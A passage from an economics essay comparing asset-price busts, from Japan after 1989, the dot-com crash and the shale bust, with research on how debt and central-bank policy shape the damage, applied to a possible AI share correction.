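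The speech is best known for Bernanke's account of what a central bank could do after its policy rate reached zero. It could promise to keep the rate there. If investors expect a policy rate of 1 percent this year and 3 percent next year, a two-year loan should cost about 2 percent. If the central bank convinces them that the rate will stay at 1 percent for both years, the loan should cost about 1 percent, even though today's policy rate has not changed. Bernanke preferred a firmer method, in which the Federal Reserve would announce a maximum yield on government bonds with up to two years to run and buy as many bonds as necessary to enforce that limit. The Federal Reserve had done something similar for almost a decade until 1951, holding long-term government bond yields at or below 2.5 percent.

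Bernanke thought that, to avoid needing such measures, a central bank should aim for inflation somewhat above zero to leave a margin for error, keep the financial system sound, and cut rates early and sharply if the economy weakens when inflation is already low. The Federal Reserve followed the last piece of advice in June 2003, cutting rates while the economy was growing. That August it began saying that rates would stay low for a "considerable period", a mild version of the promise Bernanke had described. By June 2004 consumer prices were 3.3 percent higher than a year earlier.

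### What went wrong in Japan after 1989

Japanese share and land prices soared in the late 1980s. The Nikkei, the main share index, peaked at the end of 1989 and had lost more than 60 percent by August 1992. The Bank of Japan kept raising its official lending rate until August 1990 because land prices were still climbing. It began to cut in the summer of 1991, about a year and a half after shares peaked, whereas the Federal Reserve began to cut less than ten months after the Nasdaq's peak.

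*Preventing Deflation* (Ahearne, Gagnon and colleagues, 2002), the paper the bond traders were discussing, describes three forces that held back Japan's economy in the early 1990s. Companies had built for rapid growth that never came, and slowing output made the excess capacity hard to work off. Firms had used land and shares as security for loans, so they could borrow less when land and share prices fell. Banks were slow to recognize bad loans and rebuild their capital, which limited new lending. Growth fell from nearly 5 percent in 1990 to almost zero in 1992 and 1993.

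The central bank cut the overnight interest rate from 8.2 percent in March 1991 to about 2.5 percent at the end of 1993, but inflation was falling too, so real rates fell less. Between early 1991 and the middle of 1995, the nominal rate fell by about 7.5 points, while the real rate fell by 3.5 or 5.5 points, depending on whether it is calculated using inflation over the past year or the year ahead. The bank left rates alone throughout 1994, when the economy seemed to be recovering. Consumer prices began to fall in 1995. By that October the rate was half a percent, which left almost no room for further cuts.

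Hardly anyone had foreseen Japan's slump and deflation. In the summer of 1991, Federal Reserve and private-sector forecasters expected Japan to grow by nearly 3 percent in 1992. In January 1995, ten-year Japanese government bonds yielded 4.7 percent, a rate that would have made little sense if investors had expected prolonged deflation.

To judge whether the Bank of Japan had made an avoidable mistake, Ahearne and colleagues estimated a formula linking its policy rate to expected inflation and to the gap between actual output and what the economy could produce. Using forecasts from the early 1990s, they found that the rate was if anything too low. It was too high only given what actually happened, so the bank's policy was reasonable based on the forecasts at the time.

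Ahearne and colleagues also simulated the period in a Federal Reserve model of the world economy, with Japanese rates about two percentage points lower. If the extra cut came before the spring of 1995, inflation stayed above zero for the rest of the decade. After that, rates were already too low to cut by enough. The model may overstate the effect of lower rates. Ahearne and colleagues accept that damaged banks and indebted firms probably weakened that effect, though they cannot say by how much, and they think earlier cuts would still have been worthwhile.

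They advised central banks to cut interest rates further than their main forecasts justify when inflation and rates are both near zero, because cutting too little is harder to correct than cutting too much. A central bank that cuts too much can raise rates again, though inflation runs high for a couple of years. If it cuts too little and prices start to fall, it may lose the ability to lower real rates at all. They gave the same advice on government budgets. Japan's budget, adjusted for the state of the economy, had gone from a surplus of 1.3 percent of output in 1990 to a deficit of nearly 5 percent by 1996, and they found that moderate further loosening would have helped to keep inflation positive.

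Many people blamed easy money for Japan's bubble of the 1980s, and Bank of Japan officials may have been cautious about easing because they feared starting another. Ahearne and colleagues found this caution understandable but noted that asset prices had already fallen far by the early 1990s. The fear of starting another bubble turned out to be much more relevant to the United States.

### Housing and consumer spending took over

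Home builders and households supplied the demand that technology companies had withdrawn. These figures from the national accounts are in current prices, rounded to the nearest $10 billion.

| Spending ($ billion) | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment in buildings, equipment and software | 1,490 | 1,350 | 1,370 |
| Home building | 490 | 560 | 640 |
| Household consumption | 6,770 | 7,350 | 7,740 |
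| Government purchases | 1,830 | 2,090 | 2,220 |

In 2002 home building had made up for only half of the fall in business investment, but by 2003 it had more than offset the fall. Housing starts rose from 1.57 million in 2000 to 1.85 million in 2003, although housing construction usually falls in and around a recession.

Lower interest rates help housing much more than they help computers. Doms gives a simple formula for what it costs to own a piece of capital for a year, leaving out taxes:

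UC = p × (i + δ − π)

where p is the purchase price, i is the interest rate, δ is the share of value lost to wear and age, and π is the yearly rise in the price of that kind of good. Suppose a computer costs $1,000, loses 10 percent a year to age, and can be replaced by a new model that is 20 percent cheaper each year. At an interest rate of 8 percent it costs $380 a year to own. At 6 percent it costs $360, or about 5 percent less. Now take a $200,000 house that loses 2 percent a year to wear while house prices rise by 5 percent. The yearly cost falls from $10,000 to $6,000 when the interest rate drops by the same two points.

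The example exaggerates the effect on housing, since not every buyer expects prices to rise by 5 percent. But it explains why the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates so far in 2001 without reviving technology investment, and why so much of the response came from housing instead. Demand moved between industries more than workers did. A network engineer in California was unlikely to take a construction job in Florida, which is one reason unemployment stayed high.

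Cheaper mortgages also left existing homeowners with more to spend. The average rate on a 30-year mortgage fell from about 8.5 percent in the spring of 2000 to about 5.25 percent in June 2003. On a $150,000 loan, that lowers the monthly payment from $1,153 to $828. A family could refinance and save $325 a month, or keep the same payment, borrow $209,000 and take the extra $59,000 in cash. Greenspan called such borrowing against homes "critical" in supporting consumer spending. Carmakers also offered interest-free loans after September 11, and Americans bought cars and light trucks at a record pace in October 2001.

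Without this support, the loss of share wealth should have hurt consumption badly. Greenspan put the loss at $8 trillion by late 2002, slightly more than American households spent in that year. The $74 billion lost on New York shares between 1929 and 1932 was also about equal to a year's household spending at the start of the crash. Yet household spending fell by 40 percent in money terms in the earlier slump, while it kept rising in the early 2000s. By the usual estimate that each dollar of lost wealth cuts yearly spending by three to five cents, the later loss would have lowered spending by $240 billion to $400 billion a year. Rising house prices offset part of that. They grew by 9 to 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2003, by Bernanke's figures, and far more families owned a house than a large portfolio of shares.

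It is uncertain how much deeper the recession would have been without the rate cuts. Bernanke reports a simulation of tighter policy, but it covers only 2003 to 2005. As a crude estimate, if home building had stayed at its 2000 level, spending in 2002 would have been $70 billion lower and, with the multiplier of 1.5 used earlier, output would have been about 1 percent lower. This leaves out cars, refinancing and share prices, all of which lower rates helped, and without the cuts home building would probably have fallen. But some of the increase in home building might have happened anyway. Rate cuts also take a year or more to have most of their effect, so those of 2001 probably did more to prevent a second downturn in 2002 than to shorten the first.

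### Did low rates replace one bubble with another?

In an August 2002 New York Times column, Krugman wrote that the Federal Reserve needed soaring household spending to offset very weak business investment. He quoted the bond investor Paul McCulley's remark that Greenspan would have to create a housing bubble to replace the Nasdaq one. Krugman later said he had been explaining how hard a recovery would be, not recommending a bubble.

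John Taylor, a Stanford economist, became the leading critic of what followed. His evidence rests on a formula for the policy rate that he had published in 1993:

policy rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can normally produce. If inflation is 2 percent and output is 2 percent below normal, the formula gives an interest rate of 3 percent. From 2002 to 2006 the actual rate was about two points below the formula on average. Taylor estimated how home building responds to interest rates and calculated that the housing boom would have been much smaller if the Federal Reserve had followed the formula. In *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses*, Taylor (2008) concluded that the extra-low rates had sped up the boom and so led to the bust.

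Bernanke replied that Taylor had used the wrong measure of inflation. He argued that the Federal Reserve sets rates for the year ahead, so it should look at forecasts and ignore a temporary jump in oil prices. The choice of measure matters because each percentage point of inflation changes the formula's interest rate by 1.5 points. With inflation at 1 percent in the example above, the formula gives 1.5 percent, close to the rate the Federal Reserve set. Bernanke's argument is a good defense given the information available in 2003.

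He also argued that low rates could not have caused such a large rise in house prices. Prices had begun to climb quickly in 1998, when the policy rate was around 5 percent. In 11 of 20 industrial countries, policy was tighter than in the United States by Taylor's standard, and house prices rose faster. In the simulation of tighter policy, a typical borrower with an adjustable-rate mortgage would have paid only about $75 more a month at first. New kinds of mortgage lowered payments far more, some by letting borrowers pay less than the interest they owed. Bernanke concluded that stricter supervision of lenders would have been the right remedy and acknowledged that the Federal Reserve and other agencies had acted too late.

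Taylor, in *The Fed and the Crisis*, answered that many others thought policy had been too easy, including Timothy Geithner, a former Federal Reserve official who was by then Treasury secretary. Bernanke's evidence also has a weak point, because he relied on relationships from before 2003 to argue that interest rates could not explain the boom. About a third of mortgage applications in 2003 and 2004 were for adjustable-rate loans, and looser lending may have made house prices more sensitive to the policy rate than before.

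More recent work supports a smaller role for the Federal Reserve than Taylor claimed. Horvath, Jawadi and Rothman (2024), in *Off-track monetary policy and housing*, found that his equation for house prices left out the tendency of price rises to continue from one quarter to the next. When they corrected this, the model no longer reproduced the boom. After they added a measure of financial uncertainty, it captured both the boom and the bust. In that version, following Taylor's formula would have moderated home building, but builders would still have cut back sharply afterwards, and house prices would have changed much less.

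Horvath and colleagues list other studies on both sides, which disagree partly because they measure different things. Low rates clearly encouraged building, as the Federal Reserve intended. They explain less of the rise in house prices, which was fastest in 2004 and 2005, at 15 to 17 percent a year, and continued after the Federal Reserve began raising rates in June 2004. Taylor's model also leaves out a harmful effect of higher rates. Research that Horvath and colleagues cite found that the increases from 2003 to 2006 moved mortgage lending away from regulated banks and towards investors who were more likely to withdraw their money in a panic.

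## What separates mild busts from severe ones: evidence from many crashes

The American recession of 2001 was mild, the depression after 1929 was catastrophic, and Japan stagnated for years after its boom ended. These cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered. After the dot-com crash, several economists therefore compared a larger number of busts. They mostly found that the size of the fall in share prices is a poor guide to the damage, and that borrowing, especially against property, is a better one.

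### Fifteen American crashes

Mishkin and White (2002), in *U.S. Stock Market Crashes and Their Aftermath*, identified 15 American stock market crashes in the twentieth century. They looked for falls of 20 percent or more over periods from a day to a year, and used some judgment in borderline cases. They chose 20 percent because the market fell by slightly more than that in two days in October 1929 and in one day in October 1987.

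For each crash, they checked whether lenders had become fearful by looking at the spread, or gap, between interest rates on the safest corporate bonds, rated Aaa, and somewhat riskier ones, rated Baa. For the years before 1919, they used a similar spread between good and bad railroad bonds. If Aaa bonds yield 5 percent and Baa bonds 6.5 percent, the spread is 1.5 points. It widens when lenders can no longer tell which of the weaker companies are sound and charge all of them more.

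| Effect on lending | Crashes, with the fall in share prices from peak to low |
|---|---|
| Spread barely widened | 1903 (34%), 1940 (21%), 1946 (25%), 1962 (23%), 2000–2001 (23%) |
| Acute stress that the Federal Reserve contained | 1929 (37%), 1987 (27%) |
| Some distress | 1917 (35%), 1920 (41%), 1969–1970 (31%), 1990 (15%) |
| Severe distress | 1907 (41%), 1930–1933 (82%), 1937 (39%), 1973–1974 (46%) |

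The worst economic downturns came with severe financial distress. So did most of the largest falls in share prices, so the size of a crash may matter. But some crashes of similar size had very different results. In 1903 banks were sound, the Treasury moved government money into them early, and the recession was mild. In 1907 banks and trust companies had ties to a failed scheme to manipulate copper shares. One of them, the Knickerbocker Trust Company, stopped paying depositors on October 22. Panic spread across the country, and output fell by 5.5 percent in the last three months of the year.

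The 1990 crash was smaller than the 1962 crash but caused more distress. In 1962, banks had gone decades without significant loan losses or failures. By 1990, more than 200 commercial banks were failing each year, and savings and loan associations, which specialized in mortgages, needed a government bailout of about $150 billion.

The dot-com crash supports the same conclusion more strongly than Mishkin and White could have known when they wrote in June 2002, with data through December 2001. The S&P 500 eventually fell 49 percent from its peak, more than the market lost in 1907 or 1973–1974, but the recession was mild.

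The Federal Reserve's rescues worked after the stock market crashes of both 1929 and 1987, but its later policy differed. In 1929 the New York Federal Reserve Bank told other banks they could borrow freely to take over loans to stockbrokers, which frightened lenders were calling in. The board in Washington censured the New York bank for intervening, and Mishkin and White judge that policy then stayed tight. The discount rate came down in 1930, but falling prices kept real rates high. In 1987 the Federal Reserve put $17 billion into the banking system. It then kept its policy rate about a point lower than before the crash, and the economy continued to grow.

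Mishkin and White are careful about cause and effect. In 1973–1974, most of the widening in the spread came after share prices had reached their low. Lenders also charge risky companies more when they expect a recession for some other reason, so a wide spread may reflect an expected recession as well as help cause one.

### Busts in shares and busts in housing

In a chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2003), Thomas Helbling and Marco Terrones compared falls in share prices with falls in house prices across industrial countries over about four decades. *Bubble Redux*, an article in the home builders' trade magazine *Builder*, summarized their results.

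| | Shares | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Fall needed to count as a bust | More than 37% | More than 14% |
| Average fall | 45% | 30% |
| Typical frequency | Every 13 years | Every 20 years |
| Average length | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| Loss of output | 4% | 8% |
| Booms that ended in a bust | 25% | 40% |

For each 10 points that prices fell, output losses were about 0.9 percent in a share bust and 2.7 percent in a housing bust. The IMF, quoted in the Sun Journal, attributed the difference to housing busts' greater effects on household spending and on banks, which lend heavily against property.

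The 4 percent figure is an average over share busts of every kind, so it is not a forecast for a technology bust. Helbling and Terrones measured lost output against what the country would have produced if growth had continued at its earlier pace, which overstates the damage if that pace was unsustainable. They noted that share prices after 2000 had fallen about as far and for as long as in earlier busts, but that the downturns had not been especially severe. In April 2003 they also warned, rightly, that house prices in some countries had risen enough to count as a boom.

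Cecchetti (2006), in *Measuring the Macroeconomic Risks Posed by Asset Price Booms*, started from booms instead of busts. He used quarterly data, mostly from 1970 to 2003, on share prices in 27 countries and house prices in 17, and estimated

x = a + b × d

where x is the percentage by which output is above or below its trend, and d is 1 if there was a boom three years earlier and 0 if there was not. The number b is then the average difference associated with a boom. When house prices had been at least 10 percent above trend, output three years later was 1.42 percent lower relative to its own trend. When share prices had been at least 20 percent above trend, the difference was only 0.07 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

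Averages can hide rare disasters, so Cecchetti also looked at the worst outcomes. Share booms made these outcomes worse and raised the risk that the general price level would fall far below its trend. That result matters more for a deflationary bust than the reassuring average does. But prices can fall below trend without deflation, for example by rising 1 percent when they were expected to rise 3 percent.

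Housing and credit still matter in a larger set of episodes. *What Happens During Recessions, Crunches and Busts?* (Claessens, Kose and Terrones, 2008) covers 122 recessions in 21 rich countries between 1960 and 2007, along with 58 share busts, 28 housing busts and 28 credit crunches (severe contractions in lending). Claessens and Kose later reported that recessions accompanied by financial disruption, notably a housing bust, tend to be longer and deeper than others.

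### Debt and falling prices

Housing may be dangerous mainly because people borrow so much to buy it. Suppose a family buys a $300,000 house with a $270,000 mortgage. If the price falls 15 percent, the house is worth $255,000, less than the loan, so the bank could lose money too. If the family had instead put $50,000 of savings into shares that fell 45 percent, it would have $27,500 left and no lender would lose money.

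Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor tested the role of credit directly in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), using records from 17 countries over about 140 years. They counted an episode as a bubble if prices rose unusually far above trend and then fell by more than 15 percent within three years. They separated the bubbles in which lending had grown faster than usual from the rest, and followed output for five years after the economy's peak.

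The recession after a share bubble was not much worse than an ordinary one if lending had been subdued, but recessions were deeper and recoveries slower if lending had boomed. The worst cases were housing bubbles built on credit. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2016) called share bubbles "relatively benign" in a plain-language summary, *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences*. That description fits the dot-com crash, but it would be less reassuring about AI if borrowing paid for much more of the construction.

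In *The costs of deflations* (2015), Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements studied falling prices in up to 38 economies from 1870 onward. They found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slow growth, and most of that link came from the Great Depression. Falling property prices went with much larger economic losses. They also tested for Fisher's debt-deflation mechanism and found no sign that consumer-price deflation had done more harm where debts were high, although high private debt did make falls in property prices more damaging.

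This is good evidence that deflation is not always a disaster, as American industry showed in the later 1870s. It is weaker evidence that a deflationary bust would be harmless, because the sample mixes benign deflations with those caused by collapsing demand, and the many harmless cases can obscure a few ruinous ones. Deflation has also been rare and mostly mild since the Second World War, so there are few cases of prices falling sharply in an economy with modern levels of debt.

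### Money growth after three booms

*A Natural Experiment in Monetary Policy* (Friedman, 2005) compared the United States in the 1920s, Japan in the 1980s and the United States in the 1990s. Friedman regarded them as close to a controlled experiment because all three had rapid growth, new technology, a soaring stock market and steady money growth before the peak. After the peak, money growth differed greatly among the three.

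Friedman put the three episodes on one scale by dividing the stock of money (cash plus most bank deposits) by its average over the six years before the economy peaked. The American money stock fell by a third after 1929, and total spending on output collapsed. Japan's money stock was flat at first and then rose slowly, while spending stagnated. After 2001 the American money stock rose quickly, and spending grew after a short pause.

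Share prices did not distinguish these paths early on. In a shorter version for the Wall Street Journal, Friedman observed that all three markets fell together for about a year. American shares in the 1930s then fell further than the other two, while the Japanese and later American markets stayed together for another year and a half. The gap between the peak in share prices and the peak in the economy also varied. Both came in the same quarter in 1929, but the economy peaked nine quarters after shares in Japan and two quarters after them in the dot-com crash.

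Three cases cannot establish Friedman's conclusion that money growth largely determines what happens to national income and share prices. Money growth did not vary at random across them, and Japan's banks held bad property loans that would have reduced both lending and output whatever the central bank did. Temin's objection to Friedman's account of the 1930s also applies here, because a fall in the money stock can be a result of weak spending as well as a cause. The credit explanation would also predict Friedman's results, because banks create deposits when they lend.

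### How far the studies agree

These economists agree most clearly that a crash does more harm when lenders are weak or borrowers have large debts, particularly debts secured on property. Mishkin and White reached that view from narrative history, and Jordà and colleagues from statistics. But their samples overlap. Several of the studies include the 1930s, and most include the 1970s and early 1990s, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would provide.

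Mishkin and White agree with Friedman that the central bank's response matters a great deal. The evidence comes from a few detailed comparisons. It is persuasive about panics, where a central bank can lend quickly and see the result, but less persuasive about how much cutting interest rates helps over the following years.

Of Mishkin and White's 15 crashes, only those of 1929 and 2000 clearly ended a technology boom. A depression followed the first, and a mild recession followed the second. The other 13 had causes as different as the fall of France in 1940 and the oil shock of 1973.

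Monetary systems have changed as well. The Federal Reserve did not exist in 1907, and in 1946 it was holding down interest rates on government bonds, which probably kept the spread narrow after that year's crash. Depositors have had federal insurance since 1934, so a run like the one on Knickerbocker is now much less likely at an ordinary bank. Investment funds and other lenders that do not take insured deposits can still face runs.

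Some studies also identify booms only in hindsight. Jordà and colleagues count a rise in prices as a bubble only if a fall follows. Cecchetti acknowledges that his method of finding booms guarantees a later drop, because it calculates the trend from prices both before and after the boom. Such methods can show what tends to follow a crash, but not how likely a particular boom is to end in one.

### How often a run-up ends in a crash

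In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You avoided hindsight by choosing episodes using only information available at the time. They searched American data from the 1920s onward for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such run-ups. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40 percent or more at some point in the next two years.

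The risk of a crash rose with the size of the run-up. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed about one time in five, and those that had beaten it by 150 points crashed about four times in five. Volatile prices, heavy issuance of new shares and accelerating price gains were also warning signs.

Selling after every run-up would not obviously have made money, because average returns afterwards were not unusually low. For example, if 21 of 40 industries each lose 40 percent, the average return is still zero if the other 19 each gain about 44 percent. Prices in the industries that did crash typically rose by around another 30 percent first, so someone who correctly predicted the crash could have looked wrong for months.

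### Why other shares can fall when a technology succeeds

Greenwood and colleagues studied only the booming industry. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), by Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi, offers a reason why that industry's troubles might spread through the stock market. In their model, investors are rational, but nobody knows how productive a new technology will be.

At first, only a few small companies use a new technology. Uncertainty about their growth raises the value of their shares because growth compounds. A profit of $1 that grows by 10 percent a year becomes $2.59 after ten years. If annual growth is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent, the profit after ten years is either $1 or $6.19, an average of $3.60. Investors can also spread the risk by owning many other companies, so they don't demand much extra return for bearing it.

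If the technology does well, other companies prepare to adopt it, and the whole economy comes to depend on it. Its failure would then mean a general slump, which investors can't escape by owning other shares. They demand a higher return, so prices fall. Good news about profits raises prices, but in the model the higher required return tends to have the larger effect as widespread adoption approaches.

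A made-up example shows the effect. A technology share will be worth $200 if the technology succeeds and $20 if it fails, with equal odds. Ignoring interest, it sells for $110 while failure would leave the rest of the economy unharmed. Once the economy depends on the technology, investors care more about having money when it fails, because times will be hard. Say they value each dollar received then at $1.40, and each dollar received in good times at 60 cents. The share is now worth

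0.5 × 0.60 × $200 + 0.5 × 1.40 × $20 = $74

That is a fall of a third without any bad news. Even if the chance of success rose to 60 percent, the price would be only about $83.

The same values can be applied to companies outside the technology sector.

| Company | Worth if the technology succeeds | Worth if it fails | Price before the economy depends on it | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
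| Technology firm | $200 | $20 | $110 | $74 |
| Retailer that relies on the technology | $120 | $80 | $100 | $92 |
| Water company unaffected by it | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Firm that the technology would displace | $80 | $120 | $100 | $108 |

Whether a sector rotation protects investors depends on how widely the technology has spread. If most companies rely on it, most shares fall, although by less than those of the technology firms. The best refuge would be a company that does well if the technology fails, and even an unfashionable industry would be a poor refuge if it had rebuilt its business around the technology.

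Pastor and Veronesi found support for their model in the early American railroads and the internet boom. In both, the new companies' shares moved more closely with the whole market as the technology spread. Campbell and Turner found little support for it in the British railway mania. The dot-com crash fits the model only partly. The higher required returns it predicts are consistent with the estimates of Campbell, Giglio and Polk, and almost all shares did eventually fall. But the model does not readily explain why utilities and health care companies gained about 40 percent or more in 2000.

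The model also has no defaults, bank failures or unemployment. Its share prices can fall while profits and output are rising, so it explains a correction but not a deflationary bust.

### Two explanations applied to AI

In August 2026 five economists at the European Central Bank applied Pastor and Veronesi's reasoning to AI (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026, *The AI boom*). They argue that Nvidia's share price could reasonably have risen 20-fold since 2022 because investors saw a small chance of enormous profits. As AI spreads, its risks become risks to the whole economy, so investors demand a higher return. Share prices then fall unless profits grow fast enough to compensate.

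Their other explanation is behavioral. Overconfident investors push prices above any level that future profits could justify, and when their confidence fades, prices may fall even more sharply than in the rational case. The economists think a correction is likely under either explanation. They add that AI shares could rise much further first, and that prices after a correction might still be higher than in August.

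The rational explanation does not justify calling a correction "likely". In Pastor and Veronesi's model, nobody can predict the fall, because investors who saw it coming would sell at once. The pattern appears reliable in historical accounts partly because historians study technologies that the whole economy went on to adopt. Andersson and colleagues accept that such patterns are visible only in hindsight, which is hard to reconcile with their forecast. The behavioral explanation and the frequencies that Greenwood and colleagues found are better grounds for expecting a correction.

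A rotation would be possible if investors have merely overpriced AI companies, because shares that never took part in the boom could hold their value. But if AI has become a risk to the whole economy, shares in companies that depend on it should fall too.

In practice, forced selling could spread a fall in AI shares to the rest of the market. Households in the euro area have about €440 billion in American technology shares, largely through index funds, and some may not know how concentrated those funds are. If enough of them withdraw money, the funds have to sell whatever they can, including shares in companies that have little to do with AI. Andersson and colleagues see less of an AI boom in European share prices, but they doubt this would protect European markets, which have usually fallen together with American ones. They are most worried about a correction that coincides with wider financial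 trouble, since central banks and governments have less room to respond than in 2000.

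## 2014 to 2016 and 2022: two technology-led downturns without a recession

The United States has had two technology-led downturns since 2008 without a recession. Between 2014 and 2016, drilling companies cut investment by more than 60 percent after oil prices collapsed. In 2022, technology shares lost about a third of their value while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly. Both times, most of the damage stayed in or near the industry where it began, partly because of luck.

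### The shale boom and its end

In the late 2000s American companies began combining horizontal drilling with fracking, which forces water and sand into shale rock to release oil. By mid-2014 shale supplied a quarter of the crude oil the country used. World production then exceeded demand, partly because of shale, and the price of a barrel fell from about $106 in June 2014 to under $30 in February 2016.

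The table uses the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* and *Gross Domestic Product* series, with growth calculated from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP)*.

| Year | Investment in wells and mines ($ billion) | Share of GDP (%) | Growth in real GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 180.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 2015 | 128.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 2016 | 69.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 2017 | 97.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

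Drilling investment never returned to its peak. In 2025 it was $85 billion, less than half the 2014 figure even before allowing for inflation.

Shares outside oil and gas held up reasonably well. *Lower Oil Prices and the U.S. Economy* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2016) compares share returns by industry with the S&P 500 from July 2014 to March 2016. Oil and gas shares lagged the index by 28 percentage points a year, while retailers beat it by 14 points and restaurants and hotels by 8. Steel and machinery makers also did badly, which the paper attributes mainly to a slowdown in the world economy.

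### Factories, oil towns and bondholders

Manufacturers had sold pipes, pumps and engines to the drillers. Output from factories, mines and utilities fell 1.5 percent in 2015, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2016), and the July 2016 release reported a third consecutive quarterly decline. In Oklahoma, mining companies (nearly all in oil and gas) cut 21,000 jobs between late 2014 and July 2016 and factories cut 16,000, according to the Kansas City Fed (2016), though by the end of that period factories were losing slightly more jobs than mining companies.

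In WRAL's *The Most Important Least-Noticed Economic Event of the Decade*, Neil Irwin of the New York Times called the episode a "mini-recession". US economic growth slowed from 3.4 percent to 1.3 percent in the year to mid-2016. Employment fell by 3.2 percent in Peoria, Illinois, where the equipment maker Caterpillar was then based. The drop in drilling was partly responsible, but a strong dollar and weak demand from China also hurt manufacturers and farmers.

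Workers found other jobs more easily than the theory of slow reallocation suggests. The oil industry and its close suppliers cut 166,000 jobs between October 2014 and March 2016, yet unemployment in Texas fell from 5.1 to 4.3 percent between June 2014 and March 2016. In North Dakota, where mining and logging lost two-fifths of its jobs, unemployment rose only from 2.7 to 3.1 percent. Baumeister and Kilian conclude that labor moved without much friction. Valerie Ramey, one of the economists who traced the aerospace machinery of the 1990s, replied that they were guessing how far unemployment would otherwise have fallen. James Hamilton of the University of California, San Diego, accepted their view of labor but pointed out that equipment had not moved to other industries. The number of working rigs fell by about 75 percent, and businesses such as restaurants could not use the idle ones.

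Drillers had borrowed heavily through high-yield bonds, which are issued by companies with weak credit ratings. Energy companies made up 19 percent of that market, according to Oil & Gas 360. S&P Global's *Distressed bond numbers fall but defaults accelerate* (2016) reported that in February 2016, 73 percent of high-yield oil and gas bonds yielded at least 10 percentage points more than government bonds, a common sign of distress. By mid-2016 the default rate was 15 percent among energy companies and 4.9 percent for the whole market, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch in Ausick (2016), *High-Yield Bond Defaults Top $50 Billion to Date in 2016*. Those figures imply a default rate of about 2.5 percent outside energy.

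Banks were less exposed. Loans to oil and gas companies were at most 5 percent of total lending at the major banks, and no other industry had a surge in bankruptcies like oil's. The losses resembled those on telecom bonds after 2000, which investors bore without a run on the banks.

### How cheaper fuel offset the loss

The fall in oil prices that ruined drillers also left every driver with more to spend. Baumeister and Kilian estimated how much of the lost investment this replaced. Past behavior suggested that cheaper gasoline would raise household consumption by 1.05 percent through the extra money alone. Consumption is about 69 percent of GDP, and they assumed that 15 percent of any extra spending goes on imports, so the gain to GDP is

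1.05 × 0.69 × (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.61 percent

They treated the other effects in a similar way. The total covers the seven quarters from mid-2014 to early 2016.

| Effect of cheaper oil | Change in GDP (%) |
|---|---|
| Households spend what they save on fuel | +0.61 |
| Vehicles are cheaper to run, so people spend more on them | +0.09 |
| Businesses outside oil invest more | +0.22 |
| Trade in petroleum improves | +0.04 |
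| Oil companies invest less | −0.57 |
| **Total** | **+0.39** |

A total of 0.39 percent over seven quarters is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. The 1986 oil bust was similar, with a total of −0.37 percent and no national recession.

Ramey objected to the largest number in the table. Cheaper gasoline saves drivers money but reduces American oil producers' income, so the country gains only on the oil it imports. By Baumeister and Kilian's logic, she argued, a 1.7 percent rise in the relative price of services in 2015 should have cancelled the whole benefit of cheap gasoline. Hamilton defended Baumeister and Kilian, arguing that poorer families spend far more of an extra dollar than the owners of oil companies. He cited studies of bank and card records in which people spent nearly all of what they saved on gasoline.

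Ramey is right that the drivers' gain is partly the producers' loss, but counting only imported oil avoids her objection and also puts the net effect on growth slightly above zero. The White House Council of Economic Advisers did this calculation in *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead*, part of the 2016 Economic Report of the President. The United States spent about $100 billion less on imported oil in 2015, which would have added 0.5 percentage points to growth if people spent all of the savings that year. Lower drilling investment subtracted 0.3 points.

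Consumer prices rose only 0.7 percent in 2015, but 2.1 percent excluding food and energy. This disinflation was mostly benign because it came from cheaper oil.

### The Federal Reserve's delay

In December 2015 the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point, after seven years near zero. Officials expected four more increases in 2016. Share prices then fell sharply, and the Federal Reserve left the rate unchanged until December 2016.

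Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen explained in *The outlook, uncertainty and monetary policy* (2016) how delaying rate increases could help the economy when the policy rate was already near zero. Investors had lowered their forecasts of the policy rate, which pulled down long-term rates, including mortgage rates. By June, 30-year mortgage rates were about half a percentage point lower than in December, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2016). Home building had grown by almost 10 percent in 2015 and was still growing at a similar pace.

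The delay probably mattered, but its effect is hard to isolate because, in the same weeks, China eased limits on bank lending, the dollar stopped rising and oil prices began to recover. The economy was also more vulnerable than the steady national figures suggest. In June, Yellen acknowledged that business investment outside energy had been "particularly weak" over the winter (Federal Reserve, *Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2016). Irwin argued that keeping to the planned rate increases might have caused a recession.

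### Would an AI bust have a similar cushion?

An AI bust would bring a windfall like cheap gasoline only if it began with a fall in the cost of computing, not if customers lost interest or lenders withdrew. If a new method let companies run the same models on a tenth of the chips, data center construction might collapse, but everyone who pays for AI would save money. Most of the savings would go to businesses at first and might take years to reach households. Drivers, by contrast, saw lower gasoline prices within weeks, and gasoline was about 3 percent of household spending.

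AI has one advantage over shale because much of the spending on data centers goes to imported chips and equipment. Foreign suppliers would therefore bear more of the loss than the 15 percent that Baumeister and Kilian assumed for oil investment.

Between 2014 and 2016, drilling investment fell by about 0.65 percent of GDP. That would be about $200 billion in the 2025 US economy, based on the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* figures. AI companies spend several times that amount, so a proportional cut in their spending would be a much bigger shock.

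### The technology sell-off of 2022

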